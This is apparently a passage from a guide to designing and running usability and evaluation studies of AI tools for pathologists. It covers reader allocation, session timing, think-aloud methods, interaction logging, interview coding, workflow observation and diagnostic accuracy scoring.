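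A team can check whether people remember slides from an earlier session. In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists saw 120 slides and were tested again after two and four weeks on a set in which half the slides were new. They diagnosed each slide and said whether they remembered seeing it. The new slides are essential because some people will say they recognise slides they have never seen.

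Long gaps also cause participants to drop out. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* tested doctors who examine the cervix through a magnifying instrument, with a six-week washout between two online surveys. Of the 71 who enrolled, 38 completed both. Losing five pathologists would seriously weaken a work-session study that started with 12.

NaviPath's team instead had each participant read one slide with the viewer and a different one with NaviPath. In its early interviews, the team had found that pathologists could recognise a slide from the tumour's outline and remember where the important areas were, even after several months. The xPath team had the same worry, since some participants had seen its slides before, and removed the outlines from its virtual cases.

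Using different slides with each system prevents participants from remembering a slide from the first reading, but some slides are harder than others. Each slide therefore has to appear about equally often with each system across the whole group. The NaviPath study came fairly close to this balance. All six slides were read with both systems, and the most uneven split was four people using the viewer and two using NaviPath.

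The cervical study did not use counterbalancing. Four pathologists read 19 slides without AI, then the same 19 with AI a month later. All four did better the second time. The AI may well have helped, but they had also seen the slides before and practised the task. An and colleagues shuffled the slides, but this doesn't separate the effects, because every pathologist still used the AI second. They could have had one junior and one senior pathologist start with the AI without extra work. The colposcopy study did use counterbalancing, by showing its two groups the test result in opposite orders.

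Having pathologists read the same slides with and without the AI can bias the comparison. Someone who reads a slide with the AI first may remember its answer when reading without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Using different slides for the two readings avoids this problem.

Reading the same slide twice in a row makes sense only when the AI is a second reader, because pathologists using it in practice would also remember the slide from their first read. The team should still have some participants take the second look without AI, because a second look alone may catch mistakes.

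### An allocation for 12 readers and six cases

xPath had 12 participants and six test cases, but the readings were very unevenly divided. Everyone graded one case with the viewer. With xPath, six people graded one case, five graded two and one graded four. The number depended on how quickly they learned the tool and checked its findings, so the quickest people supplied most of the AI readings.

This can make xPath look more accurate than the viewer even if it has no effect on accuracy. Suppose that the six slower people get 60% of cases right with either system, and the six quicker ones get 90% right. With the viewer, each person reads one case, so the average is 75%. With xPath, the slower people contribute six readings in total and the quicker ones 14, so the average rises to 81%. Averaging each person's results first would remove this error. But with only one viewer case per person, it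 would still be impossible to tell a weak reader from a hard case.

A balanced plan uses the same people and cases. In the table below, each number is a tumour grade, and A and B are the two cases of that grade.

| Reader | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI: 1A, 2A, 3A | Viewer: 2B, 1B, 3B |
| 2 | AI: 2A, 3A, 1A | Viewer: 3B, 2B, 1B |
| 3 | AI: 3A, 1A, 2A | Viewer: 1B, 3B, 2B |
| 4 | AI: 1B, 2B, 3B | Viewer: 2A, 1A, 3A |
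| 5 | AI: 2B, 3B, 1B | Viewer: 3A, 2A, 1A |
| 6 | AI: 3B, 1B, 2B | Viewer: 1A, 3A, 2A |
| 7 | Viewer: 1A, 2A, 3A | AI: 2B, 1B, 3B |
| 8 | Viewer: 2A, 3A, 1A | AI: 3B, 2B, 1B |
| 9 | Viewer: 3A, 1A, 2A | AI: 1B, 3B, 2B |
| 10 | Viewer: 1B, 2B, 3B | AI: 2A, 1A, 3A |
| 11 | Viewer: 2B, 3B, 1B | AI: 3A, 2A, 1A |
| 12 | Viewer: 3B, 1B, 2B | AI: 1A, 3A, 2A |

Each reader reads one case of each grade with each system and never sees a case twice. Each case gets six readings with the AI and six with the viewer, and appears once with each system in every position from first to last. That gives 72 readings, 36 per system, compared with xPath's 20 and 12. If the group includes four specialists, one should go into each block of three readers, with their row in the block assigned at random.

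The plan can't remove every order effect. A pathologist who has just used the AI may search differently with the viewer, perhaps because the AI drew attention to a feature they usually ignore. If using the AI first affects later work with the viewer more than the reverse, counterbalancing won't cancel out the difference. Comparing only the first halves gives a rough check, but leaves out half the data.

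At the average speeds in the xPath study, the six readings would take about 40 minutes, so a session with training and an interview would probably need 90 minutes. The team should first test the plan with a slow reader and use fewer cases if necessary. If a participant runs out of time, the team should leave the remaining readings undone, because giving them to a faster colleague would recreate the imbalance in the xPath study.

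## Running the session and recording what happens

The six readings in the plan for 12 readers take up about 40 minutes of a 90-minute session. The other 50 minutes need as much planning, because a rushed introduction or a badly timed question can change the readings.

### A 90-minute session

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Consent, and a check that the images load and the recording works |
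| 5–25 | Training on separate cases |
| 25–45 | Three timed readings with the first system |
| 45–48 | Questionnaire about the first system |
| 48–53 | Break |
| 53–73 | Three timed readings with the second system |
| 73–77 | Questionnaire about the second system, then a comparison of the two |
| 77–90 | Interview, with a replay of one reading |

Participants consent to the team recording their screen and voice and scoring their diagnoses. They should also know who will see the scores, since a resident may read more cautiously if a supervisor could find out about a mistake.

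Training needs separate cases so that nobody sees a test slide early. In the Impetus study, Gu and colleagues let each pathologist practise, then asked them what they thought each part of the screen meant. It's better to discover a misunderstanding at this stage than in the final interview.

The software should start and stop the clock for the timed readings. With Impetus, a reading began when the pathologist clicked to open a slide and ended when they pressed "Confirm". The researcher stays quiet, helps only if something breaks, and notes any help given.

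The questionnaire comes in two parts because people rate the first system before they have seen the alternative. In *A comparative usability assessment of computer input devices* (Rogers, Vedaraju and colleagues, 2025), 38 pathologists and trainees in Houston tried ten ways of moving around a slide. Everyone started with an ordinary mouse and rated it 3.58 out of 5 on average. Some later said they had rated it highly because they hadn't yet considered anything else. At the end, only 10 of the 38 put it among their three favourites. Varying which system comes first spreads this effect across both systems, but a direct comparison at the end is still useful.

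### Training and first impressions

Twenty minutes is a short time to learn a new viewer and a new AI, so the team has to choose what to teach. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do best, and whose medical standards it followed. They compared this to knowing a colleague's habits when asking for a second opinion.

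The Google team then wrote training material for a study in which 20 pathologists graded prostate biopsies with and without AI. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai et al., 2021) reports that accuracy figures alone didn't help, because pathologists didn't know how their own accuracy compared. The team therefore added practical advice. Since pathologists tended to grade some Grade Group 1 cancers as Grade Group 2, the team advised anyone hesitating between the two to think carefully if the AI's grade was 1.

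The pathologists read slides over eight weeks and received a summary of the training each week, but only nine of the 17 who gave feedback mentioned the advice. With AI, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly and the other eight 72%. Without AI, the figures were 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after the study, and people who remember advice may be more attentive anyway, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. The results do suggest that one slide at the start of a session won't be enough.

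One participant found the material hard to absorb without seeing the tool in use. A team could therefore start with a practice case, use it to explain where the AI tends to make mistakes, and leave a one-page summary beside the screen. Researchers at MIT have built a system that automates this kind of training for radiologists, according to Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*.

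Training can also reveal too much. If the researcher warns that the AI misses small tumours and the next slide contains one, the result shows how well pathologists follow a recent warning. Participants should get realistic training but no hints about the test cases.

Too little practice can make a good tool look bad. The Houston participants had only five to ten minutes with each device. The researchers had also set some devices to move the image too fast. After ten participants pointed this out, the researchers let people adjust the speed, and satisfaction with some of the devices rose greatly. If the settings had stayed fixed, the researchers might have blamed the devices.

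Lack of practice probably hurts results with an AI tool more than with a plain viewer, because there is more to learn. Counterbalancing doesn't correct this, since people are new to the tool whether they use it first or second. A sensible rule is to require participants to complete one practice case with each system, without help, before the timed readings start. If many can't do this within 20 minutes, the team should probably fix the tool before timing anyone.

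### In person or online

In the Impetus sessions, every participant used the same 15-inch laptop and wired mouse. Identical equipment makes the readings easier to compare, but a laptop is a poor substitute for a digital pathologist's workstation. *Being fully digital* describes workstations in Utrecht with three screens, including a 27-inch main display, and a SpaceMouse, a controller for moving around the slide. A pathologist used to that setup would see less detail at once on a laptop and would have to use a less familiar device. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that changing from a mouse to another device usually slows people down at first. Changing to a mouse may well do the same.

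Poor equipment may even favour the AI, because a tool that reduces dragging will seem more helpful when dragging is awkward. NaviPath's participants dragged the image a median of 95 times per slide with the plain viewer and once with the tool, which let them jump to recommended regions. A larger screen isn't always better, though, as some of the Houston participants struggled with the width of a 34-inch monitor.

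Online sessions make recruitment easier. Gu and colleagues ran the NaviPath sessions over Zoom, which let people in two countries take part, and participants opened both systems in a web browser. But the researcher sees less, because a shared screen doesn't show when a participant leans in to squint at a cell or answers a colleague at the door.

Network delay is a bigger problem for timing. *Digital Pathology* says that remote viewing typically needs more than 10 megabits per second and low latency (a short wait between a request and the response). Even a fast connection can have a long wait if the server is far away. *Image File Management to Support International Telepathology* (Pantanowitz, McHugh and colleagues, 2014) describes delays when pathologists at a Pittsburgh hospital viewed slides stored in China. The hospital tried to fix this by copying the files to its own data centre.

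Delay wouldn't affect both systems equally. A half-second delay on each move to a new area would add about 48 seconds to a reading with 95 moves, but only half a second to a reading with one. The AI tool would look faster partly because the connection was slow. Researchers can reduce this error by storing the images near the participants and measure what remains by logging how long each view takes to load.

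Remote reading does not necessarily make diagnoses less accurate. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2020) summarises a validation study at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center that included remote review. The study found no major disagreements between digital and glass-slide diagnoses, though the washout between readings was only two days, so the pathologists may have remembered the cases. For a tool still in development, an online session with the right specialist is probably better than a visit to whichever pathologist works nearby. If reading time is the main question, the researcher should visit the pathologist at their own desk.

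### What each recording captures

Screen video is the most useful single record because it captures faults that nobody expected, such as a cursor that jumps. But someone has to watch it all, and it doesn't show where the pathologist was looking or what they were thinking.

Interaction logs, in which the software records each click, zoom and movement with its time, are much easier to count. The figures for dragging came from NaviPath's logs, which also showed that median zooms per slide fell from 37 to six. But click counts can understate how useful a feature is. In interviews, NaviPath's participants rated the boxes that marked individual dividing cells among the most useful features, at 6.53 out of 7, yet they had opened a median of only eight. They could usually judge a cell by glancing at its box and clicked only when in doubt.

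Gu and colleagues used the same recordings to draw each person's path across the slide. On one slide, the paths of three people using the plain viewer barely overlapped, and all three missed a piece of tissue with many dividing cells. The paths of three other people, who read that slide with NaviPath, were more alike, and two of them visited the missed piece. The drawings leave out magnification, so a line across an area doesn't prove that the person saw it closely enough to recognise a dividing cell. To know how much of a slide someone examined, a team has to log the magnification of every view.

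Eye tracking narrows this down to the part of the screen the pathologist looked at. Researchers can also use it to check what people say. In an experiment that Hertzum (2024) reviews in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, participants described their work afterwards, and 88% of the screen items they mentioned matched their recorded eye movements. In 3% of cases, they mentioned something they hadn't looked at. But eye tracking doesn't show whether a pathologist recognised what they saw, since someone can look straight at a dividing cell and mistake it for a dying one.

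Interviews can explain behaviour that the other records only show. Most participants using NaviPath set the sliders that changed how the AI chose its recommendations once, then left them alone. One participant explained that moving a slider hardly seemed to change anything, and another said that adjusting them would be too much work with hundreds of slides. From the log alone, researchers could have mistaken the lack of adjustments for satisfaction with the settings. Participants may misremember or give polite answers in interviews, though, so researchers should ask about particular moments in the recording before asking for general opinions.

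### Why timed readings should be silent

Having participants think aloud helps researchers find problems. In *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, Sauro, Atkins and Lewis report that people reviewing 153 videos of software tests found 36% to 50% more problems when participants spoke than when they worked in silence.

But speaking is extra work. Hertzum's review of 29 studies found that people who talked during a task took longer to complete it than people who talked afterwards. However, MeasuringU's *Impact of TA on Task Times* describes the firm's earlier review of five small moderated studies, where results were mixed but talking generally made no difference to task time compared with silence. Diagnosis is demanding, though, and Hertzum (2013) thought that thinking aloud was more likely to affect performance when people had little attention to spare. AI pop-ups are also a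 kind of interruption, and in that experiment, *Thinking aloud in the presence of interruptions and time constraints*, people who were thinking aloud took longer to respond to interruptions.

Talking can slow a reading more with an AI tool than with a plain viewer, because the tool draws boxes that pathologists can comment on. A pathologist who spends five seconds commenting on each of 20 boxes adds 100 seconds to the reading, which could easily hide any time the tool saves.

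Talking can also change the diagnosis, especially if the researcher asks for reasons. Asking "Why did you accept that one?" can prompt the pathologist to look again, which may prevent the mistake the team hoped to observe. Hertzum distinguishes classic thinking aloud, in which people say only what is already on their minds, from a relaxed form that includes explanations and opinions. Most studies find that the classic form only slows people down, but many find that the relaxed form changes what they do. Keeping participants to the classic form is hard because they know the researchers want their views.

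The easiest solution is to time the pathologist reading in silence and discuss the readings afterwards while watching the video. In Hertzum's review, people who spoke afterwards gave more explanations and suggestions, although the whole session took longer. It's best to wait until all the readings are finished, because in one study Hertzum cites, people who discussed each task right after doing it worked more slowly and made more errors than those who waited until the end. A 90-minute session leaves time to replay only one reading, and a case in which the pathologist disagreed with the AI is a good choice. A team that needs live comments can add an untimed case or hold a separate session.

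### The UK skin cancer study

The British study *Formative Usability Testing of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology* (Alvarado, Magee and colleagues, 2025) shows what thinking aloud can reveal and how an inaccurate AI can interfere. It tested the first version of a tool that fills in reports on the two most common skin cancers. The AI analyses the H&E images, enters measurements and findings in the report, and marks the images with lines and circles to show what it measured or what the pathologist should check. The pathologist then confirms or corrects each entry.

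The study had 12 participants from seven hospitals: eight generalist consultants, one consultant who specialised in skin, and three trainees. A researcher demonstrated the tool, and each participant then used it to report one case of squamous cell carcinoma with five images, thinking aloud on video. A short interview followed.

Some participants worked through the report item by item, checking the images as they went. Others looked at the images first to find the tumour. A tool that forces everyone into one order would disrupt some participants' routines. This tool partly restricted the order, because participants could draw lines on an image only after selecting certain items in the report.

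The recordings revealed several faults in the interface. The cursor moved by itself while people were typing. A pop-up kept returning, and participants had to answer it before they could continue. To confirm an AI entry, they had to click an "X", which one pathologist naturally took to mean delete. Worst of all, some entries that participants had typed changed back to the AI's version. In routine use, that could put a mistake into a patient's report after the pathologist had corrected it. Alvarado and colleagues don't say how many participants ran into each fault, but the last one needs fixing even if it happened only once.

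Many participants found the number of marks on the images distracting and often needed reminding that they could hide some of them. They also needed reminders about drawing and editing lines. The researchers concluded that people needed more time to get used to the tool. A demonstration without a practice case was probably not enough, so some complaints may reflect the training as much as the design.

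The main problem was the AI's inaccuracy, which more practice wouldn't have solved. It had measured the side margin, the distance from the tumour to the edge of the specimen, on an image that contained no cancer. It reported no tumour growth around the nerves but marked many places to check for it, many of which contained no nerve. One pathologist said checking them would mean looking at things "you wouldn't have bothered looking at before." Participants often ignored the marks and searched for themselves.

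Corrections also took extra steps. To fix the margin, participants had to adjust the tumour's border and draw lines. One pathologist, who would normally judge the border by eye and draw a single line, called this "a step for the sake of the algorithm". Another said the case should have taken no more than five minutes. The study gives no reading times, so the conclusion that the tool slowed people down is based on what the researchers saw and what participants told them.

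Participants liked having the images and the report in one system, and some saw the benefit of pre-filled entries. But they talked mainly about the AI's mistakes in this case, so Alvarado and colleagues couldn't tell whether pathologists would accept pre-filled reports if the entries were right, which was half of what they had set out to learn.

With only one case, everyone saw the same mistakes. A second case, in which the researchers had corrected the AI's entries without telling the pathologists, might have shown whether the main obstacle was the tool's accuracy or the idea behind it. The researchers would have had to tell participants about the correction afterwards, and could not have used that case as evidence of how well the AI performs.

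### From interviews to findings

Twelve interviews of 13 minutes produce more than two and a half hours of talk, and it is easy to remember only the best quotes. The Impetus team used open coding, in which researchers label passages with short descriptions (codes) that they make up as they read. For example, when a pathologist asked "Am I supposed to assume the rest of it is normal?", a suitable code might be "unsure about tissue outside the boxes". The researchers then group related codes into themes.

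Two researchers coded each interview within a day of the session. One went first and added any new codes to a shared codebook. The other checked the work, and the two settled disagreements between themselves. They swapped roles from time to time so that the same person didn't always go first. After they had coded everything, a third researcher read all the codes and transcripts and discussed the remaining disagreements with them. The analysis produced six themes, which Gu and colleagues presented as lessons for designers.

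Coding each interview within a day helps because the researchers still remember what the pathologist was pointing at. But codes from the first few interviews can influence how they understand the later ones. Reviewing the early interviews with the finished codebook would help. The team should also record how often the coders disagreed before they discuss their codes and settle on a final version, because the final version won't show it. If the coders built the tool, at least one more coder should come from outside the team.

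Alvarado and colleagues instead sorted interview comments into categories set in advance: the task, the way the tool displayed information, the data from the AI, and anything else. This is faster than open coding and makes it easier to compare one version of a tool with the next, but an unexpected problem may end up under "anything else" and get little attention. For a first prototype, open coding is usually worth the extra time.

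Whichever method they use, researchers should check what people said against what they did. All the Impetus participants said they understood that they could improve the AI by labelling areas of a slide, but only one looked for areas to label beyond those the AI had suggested. The team would probably have thought the feature worked if they had relied on the interviews alone.

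## Judging whether the tool fits the reading routine

Questionnaires have much the same weakness as interviews. A pathologist can rate a tool highly and still search every slide as before, and people may not notice how a tool has changed their work. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) surveyed eight pathologists who had used an AI on real patients in three English hospitals. Only one agreed that it might reduce orders for extra stains, although orders had fallen at all three hospitals.

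To judge workflow integration, researchers have to observe where pathologists go first on a slide, how much of it they examine, and when they stop using the AI. In the Impetus sessions, for example, pathologists used several features in ways the designers hadn't expected.

### How Impetus worked

The 16 slides came from a public collection of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. A node without tumour cells is negative. Otherwise, the diagnosis depends on the size of the deposit: isolated tumour cells (up to 0.2 mm, or fewer than 200 cells), a micrometastasis (anything larger, up to 2 mm) or a macrometastasis (over 2 mm). The eight pathologists had no digital tool in common, so Gu and colleagues gave them a shared point of reference by having them read four of the slides with the plain viewer. These readings were not meant for comparing speed or accuracy.

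The software used a neural network to describe the appearance of each patch as 1,536 numbers. Another algorithm picked out the patches that looked least like the others, since tumour usually fills only a small part of a node. The software drew its yellow boxes around the two largest groups of these patches and showed every such patch on one of its heatmaps, the "attention map".

This method picks up anything that looks different, including harmless tissue. Boxing the largest groups also meant a small deposit was unlikely to get a box.

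Pathologists could train the AI as they worked by drawing a rough rectangle and labelling it as tumour or normal. A tumour rectangle only had to contain some tumour, so they didn't need to trace an outline. The software split the patches inside it into two groups, compared both with tissue already known to be normal, and kept the group it classified as tumour. It then retrained its model and updated the other heatmap, the "prediction map" of tumour probability.

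The software's confidence determined how much it did without being asked. It counted a patch as tumour if the estimated probability of tumour was above 0.5, and as uncertain if it was between 0.25 and 0.75. A slide was in the high-confidence group if it had more than 200 tumour patches and more than twice as many tumour patches as uncertain ones.

| AI confidence | What Impetus did | What the pathologists did |
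|---|---|---|
| High, with a large tumour | Marked the slide as diagnosed | Quickly confirmed the diagnosis |
| High, with no tumour | Marked the slide as diagnosed | Read the slide themselves anyway |
| Medium | Filled in the diagnosis form but left it unconfirmed | Showed no noticeable change in behaviour |
| Low | Showed the original slide | Read it as usual, mostly unaware of the AI |

### What the pathologists did with it

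In almost every reading, the pathologists began by zooming in on the yellow boxes and trying to label what was inside. Several liked having a definite place to start. One said the work took less effort because "I was focusing only on the attention areas", and added that this differed from their usual way of reading. On a questionnaire, the lower effort would count in the tool's favour, but the comment also suggests that part of the node went unexamined, which is worrying because the tool was poor at finding small deposits.

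The pathologists knew what to do inside the boxes but not outside them, and some asked whether they still had to search the rest of the slide. This mattered most when the boxes contained no tumour, because Impetus then gave no further guidance. Gu and colleagues suggest showing more boxes, one after another. Pathologists would then know where to look next, but they still wouldn't know whether they could stop after the last box.

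Some boxes also made little sense to the pathologists. All the participants had said they understood that the boxes marked visual outliers, but this didn't help when a box surrounded fat. Gu and colleagues propose letting pathologists click on a box to compare it with other tissue from the same slide. They would show the comparison only on request, since reading an explanation for every box would take up the time that the boxes were supposed to save.

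The attention map contained the same information as the boxes, but pathologists had to move around it and interpret the colours, and it didn't give them a clear next step.

The designers expected pathologists to use the prediction map to judge the AI's performance and decide where to add labels. Instead, pathologists alternated between studying a box and looking at the map, spending a few seconds on each. One pathologist who had found no tumour in an area described the map's weak signal there as "confirmatory and somewhat helpful". This habit seems to fit easily into the reading routine, but the reassurance may be less reliable than it appears. According to Gu and colleagues, the model relied heavily on colour, and small metastases barely change the colour of a patch. If a pathologist overlooked a small deposit, the map could easily have missed it too.

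Labelling fitted the reading routine less well. Participants rarely did it unprompted, and some asked whether they had to. The screen didn't show whether a label had improved the AI. When the map was wrong, participants tended to make the diagnosis by eye instead of correcting the map. This was sensible because a correction mainly helps with later slides, and each person had only 12. Someone who expected to use the tool for months might be more willing to train it.

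Gu and colleagues give few counts for these findings. The behaviour on confident negatives is probably the most likely to recur with other tools, because it follows from the task.

### Why pathologists rechecked confident negatives

If the AI marks a tumour deposit in a lymph node, the pathologist can check that spot, and one confirmed deposit is enough for a positive diagnosis. A negative result gives the pathologist no spot to check, so they still have to search the whole node, as they would without AI.

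The difference in work is large. Even at a quarter of full magnification, a large slide fills about 170 screens, though some of these show only blank glass. The eye-tracking recordings from Ohio fit this pattern. One pathologist correctly diagnosed a slide with a 2.29 mm deposit without looking at all of the tumour, while another never looked at a 0.27 mm deposit and misdiagnosed the slide.

If pathologists still read negative slides in full, this limits how much time an AI can save, however accurate it is. Suppose every slide takes a minute to read, and the AI cuts this to ten seconds on slides with a tumour by marking it. About 60% of the slides in the collection that Thai and colleagues used were negative. With that share, the average time falls to 40 seconds. If 80% of slides are negative, it falls only to 50 seconds.

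Some positive results also take time to confirm. A macrometastasis settles the diagnosis because there is no higher category, but if the AI marks a micrometastasis, the pathologist still has to check the node for a larger deposit.

The design of Impetus may have added to the rechecking. One participant complained that the system indicated confidence but "didn't really tell you it's negative". Under the published rules, a slide needed more than 200 tumour patches to be rated high confidence, so it is unclear how a slide that the AI classified as negative could have qualified.

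Pathologists can come to value an AI's negative results. In the survey by Browning and colleagues, eight pathologists ranked supporting a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function, ahead of supporting a cancer diagnosis. All eight had by then reported at least 50 prostate biopsies with a commercial tool, whereas the Impetus participants had spent less than an hour with a prototype. The two results may be compatible, because a pathologist can search the whole biopsy and still be glad that the AI found nothing. Browning and colleagues recommend continuing to examine all the tissue, since the AI can miss cancer.

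For negative slides, Gu and colleagues suggest displaying the five areas that look most like tumour, even if none is suspicious enough to count as positive. This would give pathologists something specific to check. It would improve safety only if the tumours the AI misses usually appear among those five areas, which developers can test on stored slides before involving pathologists.

### Behavioural signs and how to measure them

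The Impetus observations suggest a checklist of signs that also works for other tools. Each sign needs a measure that two researchers would calculate the same way.

| Sign | Log or video measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added step | Seconds per slide spent on actions that the plain viewer doesn't require | Labelling a box |
| Replaced step | First area viewed at high magnification, and whether the pathologist scanned the whole slide beforehand | Going straight to a box |
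| Skipped step | Share of the tissue viewed at 10 times magnification or more, compared with the same person's share in the plain viewer | Stopping after the boxes |
| Timing of AI use | Time from opening the slide to first using each AI feature, and whether the pathologist had already entered a diagnosis | Opening the prediction map after studying an area |
| Ignored feature | Share of slides on which the pathologist opened the feature or acted on it | The attention map |
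| Return to manual reading | Time and tissue viewed between the last use of the AI and the diagnosis | Reading by eye after a wrong prediction |
| Conflict with reporting rules | Number of AI entries that the pathologist overwrote, and of cases that the AI marked as finished before anyone opened them | A slide already marked as diagnosed |

Most of these measures need a record of what was on the screen at each moment. Liao and colleagues recorded pathologists with a viewer that saves the position of the view ten times a second. For an AI tool, the log should also show which boxes or maps were visible. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a pathologist went to an area because of the AI or found it independently.

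To calculate the share of tissue viewed, the team first has to exclude the blank glass. Thai and colleagues used software that separates tissue from background by colour, and checked the results by eye because stains and scanning faults can cause errors.

They also used two measures of movement. Zooming is the total change in magnification, counting each doubling or halving as one, so going from 2 times to 16 times and back counts as six. Scanning is the distance the eyes travel across the slide, adjusted for magnification. A team without an eye tracker could approximate it from the movement of the view. In Drew and colleagues' 2021 study of breast slides, which Thai and colleagues cite, more scanning was associated with greater accuracy, but more zooming was not. If a tool greatly reduces scanning, the team should therefore check whether pathologists are missing anything.

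Eye tracking can help explain why a pathologist missed a tumour. If the tumour never appeared on the screen at a useful magnification, the pathologist needed help with navigation. If they looked at it for half a second or more and still called the slide benign, Thai and colleagues class the miss as a decision error. In that case, another box around the same spot probably wouldn't have helped. But eye trackers aren't always precise enough to show whether someone looked at a small box. In five of the Ohio recording sessions, the average error was about 90 to 380 screen pixels.

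Each measure needs to be taken with both the AI and the plain viewer, over several slides. Eight of the Ohio pathologists saw some of the same slides again a year later. Their diagnoses matched in 57 of 70 cases, and their eye movements could differ considerably between the two readings. A single unusual reading with the AI therefore isn't good evidence that the tool changed anything.

The numbers also need interpretation, because the same behavior can be a good or bad sign. NaviPath's navigation cues were meant to reduce movement around the slide, whereas the extra checking by xPath's users added to their work, even if some of it was worthwhile. The Impetus designers wanted pathologists to return to manual reading when the AI had low confidence, but a return when the AI was confident meant that the pathologist had seen the help and decided not to rely on it. Evaluators can't tell these two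 cases apart unless the log also records the AI's confidence.

A tool can change a pathologist's behaviour before it displays anything. In one of the English cases, the pathologist had to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. The pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a stain, but entered a benign diagnosis, expecting the AI to flag the area if a stain was needed. The AI did flag the area, which turned out to be cancer. In the record, the AI appeared to have found a cancer that the pathologist had missed. Though this is only one case, it shows why a team should compare readings made before the AI's output appears with readings where no AI output will follow. Replaying the video with the pathologist would also help, because that expectation could not have been found in any log.

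Conflicts with reporting rules are easy to miss in a session because participants often choose from a short list of diagnoses instead of writing a full report. For example, pathologists sometimes describe a small area in a prostate biopsy as suspicious but not conclusive. The detection software in the English study had no separate category for this because it labeled slides only as suspicious or not suspicious. To find such problems, the team can ask participants to complete their hospital's usual report for at least one case, then count the entries that the AI couldn't fill in or that participants had to change.

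### Observing a working department

Even a careful log records an unusual way of working. In a session, pathologists typically read one slide after another, with no other cases waiting and no colleague to consult. The Impetus participants also had no patient histories, which they said make diagnosis faster and more accurate by helping them know what to look for and where.

Researchers can learn about these conditions by observing a pathology department. *Streamlining a Patchwork* (Geisler, Amperidou and colleagues, 2025) followed the move to digital work in a German university hospital department with about 100 employees. In 2022 and 2023, the researchers observed pathologists, laboratory staff and office staff in 11 sessions totalling 30 hours. They also held two focus groups and an interview with the people leading the change. The new scanners arrived about nine months late, and pathologists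 still weren't using digital slides for routine diagnosis when the study ended. The researchers therefore saw the routine that an AI tool would have to fit, but didn't see anyone read with AI.

The staff worked on many cases at once. When a pathologist ordered another stain, the case went back to the laboratory and returned later, so one diagnosis could involve several separate readings. A session in which people finish each slide in one go wouldn't test whether a tool supports these interrupted readings. For example, if the tool didn't save which boxes the pathologist had already checked, people might not notice until a case came back from the laboratory.

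Much of the work ran through the laboratory information system, which holds the record of each case. Pathologists dictated their findings into it, and office staff transcribed the recordings where necessary. The department introduced speech recognition to reduce this work, but the software made so many mistakes that staff had to keep checking and correcting its text. A pathologist trying the software in a session might still have found it convenient, because someone else would have been correcting the mistakes. A team should therefore ask who else handles a tool's output and observe some of those people too.

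How the AI connects to the laboratory system also affects the routine. At one of the English hospitals, pathologists opened the AI directly from that system. At another, the hospital exported the images overnight and pathologists found the results in a separate list. Kalra and Johnston argue that switching between systems like this makes work less efficient. The two arrangements could look identical in a session if the researcher opens the slide beforehand.

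Pathologists can't easily measure all this themselves. Vodovnik (2024), in *Non-diagnostic time in digital pathology*, wanted to know how long a Norwegian department spent on tasks that are necessary but don't directly contribute to the diagnosis. He concluded that one person couldn't both diagnose and time these tasks, because they repeatedly interrupt the reading, so he relied on general observation instead.

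A separate observer can do the timing, as studies in other specialties show. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, one trained observer followed each doctor for a shift and recorded every change of task, using a list of tasks that the researchers had already tested. They had also agreed on how to record two tasks at once. *Measuring Workflow Interruptions in Endoscopy* describes a simpler tool for counting interruptions that an observer can see. It requires no equipment, and occasional observation may be enough to identify the common causes.

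In pathology, the list of activities to record could include reading slides, checking AI output, looking up the patient's history, using the laboratory system, dictating, talking to colleagues and waiting for images to load. The observer should also note what interrupted a reading and whether the pathologist started the slide again afterwards. The observer doesn't have to judge the diagnosis, so a trained researcher who isn't a pathologist could do the recording.

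The team should watch the same pathologists before the AI arrives, in the first few weeks of use, and again some months later. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes an Antwerp laboratory where biopsies took longer to report during the first three months with AI than a year earlier, but less time after that. An observer who came only in the first month could mistake unfamiliarity for a poor fit. In *Some observations on the experience of AI decision support systems*, Procter, Rouncefield and Tolmie describe a two-year study of how pathologists' work changed while they tried out AI for prostate cancer, but few developers can wait that long for answers about a prototype.

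Observing pathologists in their department also has weaknesses. Cases differ from day to day, so a week with AI may go faster only because its cases were easier, and pathologists may work differently when someone is watching. Work sessions are better for comparing how pathologists read the same slides with different tools.

A team can also use what it learns in the department to make its sessions more realistic. It can provide each patient's history and the hospital's usual report form, and it can interrupt one untimed reading halfway through. The team can then see from the log whether the returning pathologist continues from where they stopped, searches the same tissue again or goes straight to the AI's boxes.

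## Measuring added value to diagnosis

A team has to score pathologists' readings to learn whether a tool improves their diagnoses, since watching where they go on a slide doesn't show this. With xPath, pathologists graded more cases correctly but took longer, so a team that measured only accuracy or only time would have kept or dropped the tool depending on which it chose.

### Scoring the diagnoses

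The simplest score is agreement, the share of readings that match the reference diagnosis. For cancers with grades, the team should also record the direction of each grading error, because a patient may miss out on treatment if the grade is too low or have treatment they don't need if it is too high.

If the task is to find something, such as a metastasis, one score isn't enough, because pathologists can miss real metastases or report false ones. In *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer*, Fayzullin, Savelov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI on 514 lymph-node slides, about a week's colorectal cancer work at a Moscow hospital. The AI flagged all 102 slides with metastases and 27 of the 412 without. Its sensitivity (or recall, in computer science), the share of slides with metastases that it flagged, was 102/102, or 100%. Its specificity,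 the share of slides without metastases that it did not flag, was 385/412, or 93%. Its precision, the share of flagged slides that had metastases, was 102/129, or 79%.

Precision depends on how common the disease is. If only 51 of the slides had contained metastases, with the same 412 clean ones, the AI's precision would have been 51/78, or 65%. A work session usually includes a higher proportion of slides with disease than a normal day's work, so precision measured there tends to be too high.

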